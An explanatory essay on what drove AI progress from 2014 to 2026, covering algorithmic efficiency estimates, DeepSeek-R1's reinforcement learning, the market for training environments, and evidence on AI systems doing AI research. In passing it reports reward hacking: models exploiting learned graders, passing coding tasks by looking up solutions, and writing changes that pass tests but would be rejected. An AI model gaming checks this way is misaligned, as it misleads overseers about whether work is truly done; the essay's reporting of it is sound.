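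If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using as much as 22,000 times more compute. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Measured in doublings, a little under two-thirds of the combined gain came from compute. In a second calculation, based on how much each factor reduced the predicted loss, compute accounted for 60–95% of the gain. Between an early Transformer language model of 2018 and GPT-3, 93% of the improvement came from more weights and text.

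The switch to raw text did not clearly speed up progress in methods. Ho and colleagues compared rates of progress before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after every date, but the difference was large only when the dividing date was the start of 2017, and they could not have detected a small change with their data. Compute did rise sharply around 2018–2019, then returned to its earlier growth rate. The free labels in raw text may therefore have mattered mainly because they made buying far more compute worthwhile.

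As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, the 22,000-fold figure comes from extending a trend and relies on the assumption that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. None of their models shows a saving anywhere near 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by training models themselves. They first took a small modern Transformer and undid individual improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting the weights. Most of these had each saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the recurrent network that Transformers replaced, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

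They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million weights. To reach a fairly easy loss, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer. For a harder one it needed 29 times as much, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending both trends to the compute of a large 2023 model, about 10²² operations, gives these gains:

| Change | Saving in compute |
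|---|---|
| From LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's division of compute | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings. On this reading, a few people had two very good ideas, and most of the later "progress in methods" came from using those ideas in larger and larger models. As with AlexNet, a new design helped so much because compute was growing.

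The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which model is used as the baseline. The mixture of experts, a later improvement, uses only part of the network for each token and roughly halves the compute needed at any size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models would always be twice as efficient, so the measured improvement would be 0% a year.

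The result's weak point is that it depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ operations. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time scaling LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs could narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the multipliers shifted, but the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain.

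### The falling cost of GPT-2

Tracking the price of a fixed result avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's chips, which cost about $43,000. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) reports that in January 2026 he trained a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, using eight newer chips for about three hours at a cost of $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

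*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a 700-fold fall in training time over the same years and credits it entirely to better algorithms. Karpathy's account doesn't support either claim. OpenAI's run took 55 times as many hours as his, on different chips, and he credits the lower cost to improvements in hardware, software, algorithms and data.

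Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better learning algorithms 5-fold, software that uses the chips more fully 2.5-fold, and better data 8-fold, which multiply to 600-fold. The hardware figure could well be higher. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the researchers behind the LSTM comparison, estimates that the price of computation had already fallen about 10-fold by 2024, which would leave 60-fold rather than 100-fold for everything else.

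Patel and Han tested the contribution of data directly by taking one published recipe for building a model and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and training small models on combinations of the two. On fairly easy test questions, better text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. But they estimate the combined gain at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. Some of the benefit must overlap, or the estimates are noisier than they look.

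The advantage of better text may also be smaller for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. Patel and Han add that much research on model design was meant to keep huge training runs from failing, and that small-scale tests don't measure this benefit.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* disputes how much of the gain from data comes from quality. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same small collection of text about ten times over, which uses compute less efficiently than training on new text. With the amount of text held fixed, the article estimates that quality accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold gain. On that view, the main improvement was having enough text and knowing how much to use.

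### Why the estimates differ

The same article covers the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Everyone uses the same text and eight chips, so the records mainly reflect better methods. The table compares the resulting rate with the others.

| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given loss, published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
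| Gundlach and colleagues | Compute to reach a given loss, extended to large models, without better data, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Compute to train a small GPT-2, same text and size, 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Patel and Han | Compute to reach a test score, small models, with better data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Karpathy | Dollars to match GPT-2's test score, with cheaper chips, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
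| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including what follows the raw-text stage | 10-fold |

Most of the disagreement is about what to count. Karpathy's figure includes cheaper chips. The speedrun leaves out better training text and any method that helps only in large models. Training on text that resembles a test can raise the test score but may not improve the loss on ordinary prose. Most of these figures barely reflect human feedback, although it greatly improved InstructGPT.

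Forecasters tend to call any gains that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Millidge (2025) objects to this name in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, because much of the improvement may come from better data.

The highest estimate comes from Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, who gives an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold a year in a piece for Epoch AI. He acknowledges a weakness in his earlier method, which assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times lower. Ho also finds 10-fold a year hard to reconcile with how little designs have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet both are recognisably Transformers.

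The safest estimate seems to be a yearly gain of 1.5 to 3 times in the raw-text stage, with small models near the low end and large models near the high end.

### People, chips and money rose together

Until 2024, people did nearly all the work behind better methods and better data. If people were the bottleneck, progress should have depended on how many of them there were. In figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff at the leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2022 and 2025, while the compute used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. The same investors' money paid for both staff and compute, and salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model.

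The historical record can't show which input determined the rate of progress, because all the inputs grew at once. Suppose progress equals people^a × compute^b. The exponents are elasticities, so a is the percentage by which progress rises when the number of people rises by one percent and compute stays fixed. If people and compute both triple every year, progress grows 3^(a+b)-fold each year, and we can infer only the sum of a and b from the record. For example, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 would produce the same record as a = 0.2 and b = 0.8.

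Yet the two worlds would respond very differently to automation. Ten times as many researchers with the same chips would multiply progress by 6.3 in the first and by 1.6 in the second. Compute actually grew somewhat faster than staff, which helps a little in telling the two worlds apart, but not enough given how uncertain the measures of progress are. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could find out which world we are in by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, though this would be expensive.

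The speedrun comes closest to a case in which people kept working while compute stayed fixed. Its contestants made rapid gains on eight chips, so human ideas can produce progress without more hardware. But their model is tiny and trains in minutes, so each experiment takes little compute, and some of their tricks probably won't work at larger scales.

Steady progress alongside a fast-growing workforce may also mean that ideas were getting harder to find. A company whose staff grows 2.5-fold a year has about 16 times as many people after three years. If they still cut the compute needed by the same proportion each year, each person contributes about a sixteenth as much to that yearly gain as before. Cunningham and colleagues note the same pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth requires ever more research.

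The comparison exaggerates the decline in some ways. The staff figures include salespeople and managers as well as researchers. They also cover only a few large companies, while many of the methods came from a wider field that probably grew more slowly. The period they cover barely overlaps with the efficiency trend, which ends in 2023. Larger teams may also duplicate each other's work, which would lower output per person even if good ideas were as plentiful as ever.

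On the other hand, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a good part of the yearly gain came from running the Transformer at larger scales rather than from recent discoveries. The efficiency figures would then overstate how much new ideas contributed each year, while the number of people looking for them kept rising.

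## Learning from automatically checked answers, and the faster progress since 2024

Human feedback made language models more useful, but it works badly for hard problems. A contractor can quickly say which of two summaries reads better, but checking two pages of mathematics takes time and skill. In 2024 developers began training models heavily on problems that a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to show it how to succeed, as with AlphaGo Zero.

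OpenAI trained o1 in this way on maths and coding problems. The first versions, released in September 2024, were the first reasoning models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version of the method in detail.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large model that had learned only to predict text. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Training repeated five steps:

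1. The computer puts a question into a fixed template, which asks for the reasoning first and then the answer, each between its own markers.
2. The model writes 16 responses. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. A program scores each response. In maths it compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 or 0, and in coding it runs the tests. Responses also earn a reward for using the markers correctly. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
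4. The computer compares each response with the other 15 by calculating A = (r − m)/s, where r is the response's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 and s is their standard deviation.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in responses with a positive A more likely and those in responses with a negative A less likely. A cap limits how much any one update can change, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

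Suppose all 16 responses use the markers correctly and 4 of them are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training took 10,400 updates of 32 questions each, and the model wrote about 5.3 million responses in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, though nobody had asked for longer ones. The model began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

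People still influenced the result. After 8,200 updates, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, had also trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which almost certainly included many worked solutions. Guo and colleagues conclude that it already had much of the potential. R1-Zero needed no solutions written for its training, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it started from a model that was already trained.

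### Why the released model used human-readable examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at writing and following instructions. To build R1, the model it released, DeepSeek went back to V3 Base and first trained it on a few thousand readable solutions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, R1-Zero wrote the solutions and a program kept the correct ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

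DeepSeek then added more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, a round of training on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives scores at different stages of training.

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After more practice on reasoning | Released R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
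| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Answering typical user requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The human-edited examples mainly helped R1 follow instructions and handle everyday requests. R1 was only slightly better than R1-Zero at the maths contest and worse at the science questions. A reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. The company says it added the examples mostly for product reasons. As with InstructGPT, people were needed to make the model pleasant to use, but this time they contributed little to its ability to solve hard problems.

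### Writing tasks, environments and graders

R1's training needed a lot of problems with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them. It also chose not to use a neural network to mark reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find answers that score well without being right, a problem called reward hacking.

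Most of these problems came from textbooks, contests and websites, but few ready-made collections exist for office work or long software projects. Developers therefore pay for environments, which are practice versions of the software a worker would use, and for tasks to do in them. Each task comes with a grader, usually a program, that scores the outcome. For example, an environment might be a copy of Airbnb, and the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates.

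In early 2026 Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at companies that build or use environments. They report these prices:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

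Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. If it spent all of that on tasks, it could buy 500,000 to 5 million of them at these prices, compared with the 88,000 problems that DeepSeek listed.

Writing a good task is hard. Models have passed coding tasks by looking up the solution, or by finding a later version of the project with the bug already fixed. Graders usually need many rounds of correction before they are hard to cheat. The difficulty also has to suit the model. If a model succeeds 2% of the time, it has a 28% chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 16 attempts, and a 73% chance in 64. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. Tasks therefore become too easy as models improve, and someone has to keep making harder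 ones.

The work also requires more expertise than labelling photographs did. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier of such data describes a shift around 2024 from low-skilled online workers to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that the experts who helped write GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, had 14 years' experience on average.

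Barber and Denain call the supply of good tasks a key bottleneck. Their interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have a reason to say good ones are scarce, but prices partly support their claim. By one company's estimate, training on a task uses about $2,400 of compute, more than most tasks cost. If suppliers could easily make more good tasks, developers would probably buy them. Even so, total spending on environments is small compared with spending on compute. OpenAI's research compute is projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026.

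### How much of this work models do

Models were already doing part of the work for R1. The programming-contest websites did not publish their tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek kept the tests that passed solutions known to be correct and caught solutions known to be wrong. People had written those solutions, but nobody had to write the tests. A DeepSeek model also made the comparisons used to train R1's reward model for helpfulness, as contractors had done for InstructGPT.

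By 2026 models could generate many new maths and coding problems, because a program can discard the faulty ones. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites guesses that AI companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reviews attempts to generate whole environments, since people cannot write thousands more tasks for every field. It warns that a model's score on generated tasks is easy to inflate, so the real test is improvement on human-written tasks it never trained on.

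Quality remains the problem. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that many people let a model write a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training. Another worried that contractors were secretly using language models to do their work. Peter McIntyre, who runs the training-environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that building environments depends heavily on human experts and that going too fast would "just produce slop". His company trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, and few people are good enough at writing such attacks.

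None of these accounts quantifies how much of the work models do. They suggest that models do much of it where a program can check the result, but that people still do most of it where checking takes judgement.

### Silver and Sutton's case against human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data had become the limit on AI. They wrote that developers had used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon would, and that progress from imitating people was slowing.

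Silver and Sutton also thought that human judgement limits what a model can learn. If an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the model can never learn that the expert was wrong to reject an experiment that would have worked. A model trained only on what people thought 300 years ago would reason about physics as Newton did, however clever it was, because people got beyond Newton by doing experiments. Silver and Sutton wanted models to learn mainly from the measured results of their own actions.

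Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through practice, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

R1-Zero supports them on maths. Their claim that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing" is harder to confirm, because they give no measurements. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score among non-reasoning models barely moved in the year after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but rose by 11 points in the year to February 2025, shortly before the essay appeared. Some of that rise may have come from newer training methods.

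The ceiling is a stronger argument, but it is hard to avoid outside maths and code. Silver and Sutton suggest that a health assistant could learn from users' heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Such results take weeks or months to arrive, while a program marks a maths answer almost at once. They also propose using a neural network to turn a vague goal, such as getting fitter, into a reward based on several measurements, and using feedback from users to correct it. But DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to mark reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them. It rewarded R1 for satisfying users only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training with that reward led to reward hacking.

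### When progress sped up

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record on its index, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, almost twice as fast. The same approach dated a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizon to October 2024. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every five.

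Epoch AI's estimate rests on only seventeen data points. When it repeated the calculation on random resamples of its data, 90% of the results put the speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold and dated it between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines fitted better than one in 80–90% of resamples, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. Epoch AI did not test whether a smooth curve would fit better than two lines.

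In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a harder test, using eight kinds of curve, some of them smooth. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. For three measures (the index, the time horizon and a set of maths tests), separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Epoch AI found no speed-up in the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, the coding test that allows only five attempts. A single straight line predicted those scores best, possibly because developers had not aimed their training at such tight limits. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change.

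GPT-4 probably explains part of the April 2024 date. It was so far ahead in 2023 that the record barely rose for a year, so a line fitted to that period looks flat. When other models overtook it in 2024, progress seemed to speed up even before reasoning models appeared. Ordinary models also rose 11 points in the following year, which is closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the ordinary models' long-run average of 6. Comparing 14 with 6 may therefore exaggerate how much reasoning models changed the pace.

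### Four explanations

The main explanations make different predictions about what should happen next.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Models depend less on human examples | The faster pace lasts while new checkable tasks keep coming |
| Developers scaled up reinforcement learning from almost nothing | The old pace returns once it takes a large share of compute |
| Models compute more for each answer | The old pace returns once longer answers become too slow or expensive |
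| The tests suit tasks that a program can check | Fast progress continues on those tests but not elsewhere |

At first, scaling up reinforcement learning added little to the total compute needed to train a model. If it takes 1% as much compute as the raw-text stage, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%, and multiplying it by ten again roughly doubles the original total. A third tenfold increase would take the total to 11 times the original, which few companies could afford quickly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as the raw-text stage for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4 three months later. Companies should therefore have been running out of room for tenfold increases that add little to the total by late 2025, and some forecasters expected progress to slow to its old pace in 2026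 or 2027.

It had not returned by the middle of 2026. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, and to 162.5 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Both rises are about 15 points a year. No model had beaten that score by early August, but two months without a record is not unusual. The pattern is similar for the time horizon. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was slightly above the faster trend for tasks that a model completes half the time, and on the trend or just below it for tasks completed 80% of the time.

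This counts against the simplest version of the compute explanation, though a slowdown could still come in 2027. Total compute also kept growing, so developers could expand reinforcement learning without taking compute from other stages. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about double the 2025 figure.

More computation per answer clearly helps, as R1-Zero's longer responses showed, but it doesn't seem to have kept up the pace of progress by itself. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that compute more for each answer. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5, which is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The standard versions improved by 8.7 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 12 points a year, though GPT-5.5 may also have computed more per answer than GPT-5. Each score is uncertain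 by two or three points.

The choice of tests probably makes the speed-up look more general than it was. Epoch AI notes that all three measures that show a speed-up concentrate on programming and maths, which developers have targeted. In a smaller example from DeepSeek, practice on reasoning problems raised the score on the AIME maths test by 15 points but the score for typical user requests by less than 6. Guo and colleagues also saw little gain over V3 in software engineering, because checking answers took so long that they did little training on it.

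The best evidence that learning without human solutions mattered comes from comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, since both were trained from the same base model. Epoch AI estimates that R1's extra training took about 18% as much compute as training V3. R1 scored almost 7 points higher on the index, which is more than ordinary models typically gain in a year. The added training compute is far too small to explain that gain alone. R1 also uses much more compute for each answer, but it learned to make use of long answers through the extra training.

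So removing a human step seems to have sped up progress, at least on tasks that a program can check. As with AlexNet, the gain depended on having enough compute. The change also created new work for people, since models that learn from practice need a constant supply of tasks and graders. We can't tell from the 2026 figures how long the faster pace would last with a fixed supply of either, because companies were adding more of both and AI systems were taking on more of the research. According to Globaia, a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. The assessment covers only one company, and Anthropic kept most of the key evidence secret.

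## AI systems doing AI research, 2025–2026

DeepSeek's researchers wrote no solutions for R1-Zero to imitate, but they still had to develop the training method, build it and decide whether it had worked. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a new way of adjusting a model's weights would save compute. She has to decide whether to test this idea before the others on her list, write the code, run it on the available chips and fix it when it crashes. Then she has to judge whether a small improvement is real and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. By 2026 AI systems were doing some of the work at each of these stages, but there is much more evidence about how well they code than about how well they choose ideas and judge results.

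### Two trials of AI coding tools

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes, in large projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best coding models.

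Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. They spent less time writing code, but writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its output took more time than they saved. They also knew their projects so well that they learned little from the model, so the result may not apply to people working on unfamiliar code.

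METR began a second trial later that year, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both estimates have ranges that include zero effect, from 38% shorter to 9% longer for the returning developers and from 15% shorter to 9% longer for the new ones.

By then the design had stopped working, because it needs people to do some tasks without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that many developers now rely on AI so heavily that they won't join a control group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Other developers took part but withheld some of their tasks, as had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant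 describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have helped more.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI on all ten would save an hour and a half, or 15%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the trial because she wants to use AI for them, the trial will show no benefit. It is also harder to measure how long each task takes when a developer has several AI agents working on different tasks at once. METR therefore thinks the AI tools of late 2025 probably sped developers up, possibly by much more than it measured, and it is redesigning the study.

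Surveys don't need a control group, but they depend on people's own estimates. When METR (2026) asked people about their use of AI in March 2026, the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This gap would make sense if people use AI partly for tasks that they otherwise wouldn't have thought worth the time. METR considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but a flawed one because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In its first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

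### How much code Claude writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed published figures on AI coding inside an AI company. It reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Claude is very probably the main cause, because the growth began and then sped up when Claude gained new abilities.

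Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Models may also use more lines than a person would for the same job. Passing automatic tests doesn't guarantee quality either. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 check of AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. Anthropic's figure counts only code the company accepted, so it should include fewer such failures, but accepted code can still be unnecessary or hard to maintain.

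As a rough model, suppose research output equals code^a × other work^(1−a), where a is the share of a researcher's effort that went into coding before AI. If a is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of today's code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa's higher estimate assumes no padding.

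An outside estimate from April 2026 is slightly lower. The AI safety group Redwood Research doubted a circulating claim that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made the company's staff four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that AI was having the same effect as if staff worked about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It added that well-informed employees probably believed a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

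In October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The figure came partly from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

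### Searching for a better score

Some research problems come with a score that a computer can calculate, so nobody has to judge each attempt. Google DeepMind designed AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025, for problems of this kind. The system works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs the program and returns a score.
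2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions of the program from its database and shows them to a language model along with their scores.
3. The model, a version of Google's Gemini, proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve saves the promising versions and returns to step 2.

AutoML-Zero had used much the same loop, but it changed its programs at random. Because a language model has learned from a vast amount of code, far more of its changes make sense, and it can edit ordinary programs of any kind. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

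Google used AlphaEvolve on its own AI research too. It sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened training as a whole by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. The larger benefit was probably the time saved for Google's engineers. DeepMind reported that this kind of optimisation had taken experts weeks, and now took days of automated experiments.

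In March 2026 Karpathy tried something similar on the program he had used to train a model that beat GPT-2 for $73. He let an AI agent edit the training code, train a small model for five minutes, keep the change if the loss fell, and repeat. The agent could run about a hundred of these experiments overnight. In about two days, it found about 20 changes that also worked in a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Several fixed things Karpathy had overlooked when tuning the program by hand, despite his two decades of experience.

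The agent sped up Karpathy's program by about 12%. At the NanoGPT speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year, a 12% gain takes about three months. The comparison somewhat favors the agent, because Karpathy's program was newer and probably had more easy improvements left. Karpathy concluded that people are now the bottleneck wherever results are easy to measure, because they slow the search by taking part in it.

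Anthropic reports an even larger gap on an internal test in which a model had to make a piece of research code run faster. Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher typically makes it about four times as fast in four to eight hours.

In all these cases, people had already done the part that is hardest to automate. They had picked a problem worth solving, supplied a working program, and found a score that was quick to calculate and hard to cheat. Karpathy's agent also depended on the fact that, for his problem, changes that help a small model after five minutes of training usually help a larger one. Many of the most valuable ideas would not show their full value in short runs on small models. The Transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, grew with scale, so such runs would have greatly understated it.

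### Choosing experiments and judging the results

When experiments need a lot of compute, a good researcher saves compute by running fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this skill by giving Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments so that coding skill made no difference. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best expert attempt on each task.

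For the imaginary laboratory with enough chips for five experiments a week, getting 2.3 times as much out of the same chips would be like having enough for eleven or twelve. The models' advantage is recent. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held throughout, the best model of December 2025 would have needed three or four times as much compute as the best expert.

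In a Princeton test from August 2026, however, AI agents wrote two research papers, and the original researchers rejected both.

The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. *TasteVal* gives a model a problem and scores how efficiently it makes progress. To write a paper, an agent also has to decide which findings matter, notice where its evidence is weak, and persuade an expert. Mistakes can build up over these steps, and the agent gets no score along the way that would reveal them. The Princeton agents also presumably used an older model, since Opus 5.5 came out only around late September. With a doubling time of three months, even a small difference in date could change the outcome. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the judges, who know the subject better than almost anyone, may hold the work to an unusually high standard.

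Interviews with researchers fit the more cautious reading. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff in autumn 2026, and they described AI mainly as an assistant. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon do so. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

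Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude completed an open-ended safety research project by itself, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and deciding what to try next without instructions at each step. People at Anthropic still direct and review most of Claude's work, but they now assign it hours of work at a time instead of short pieces of code.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR went into Anthropic to assess whether the company's models were improving faster, which coding speeds and test scores don't show. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

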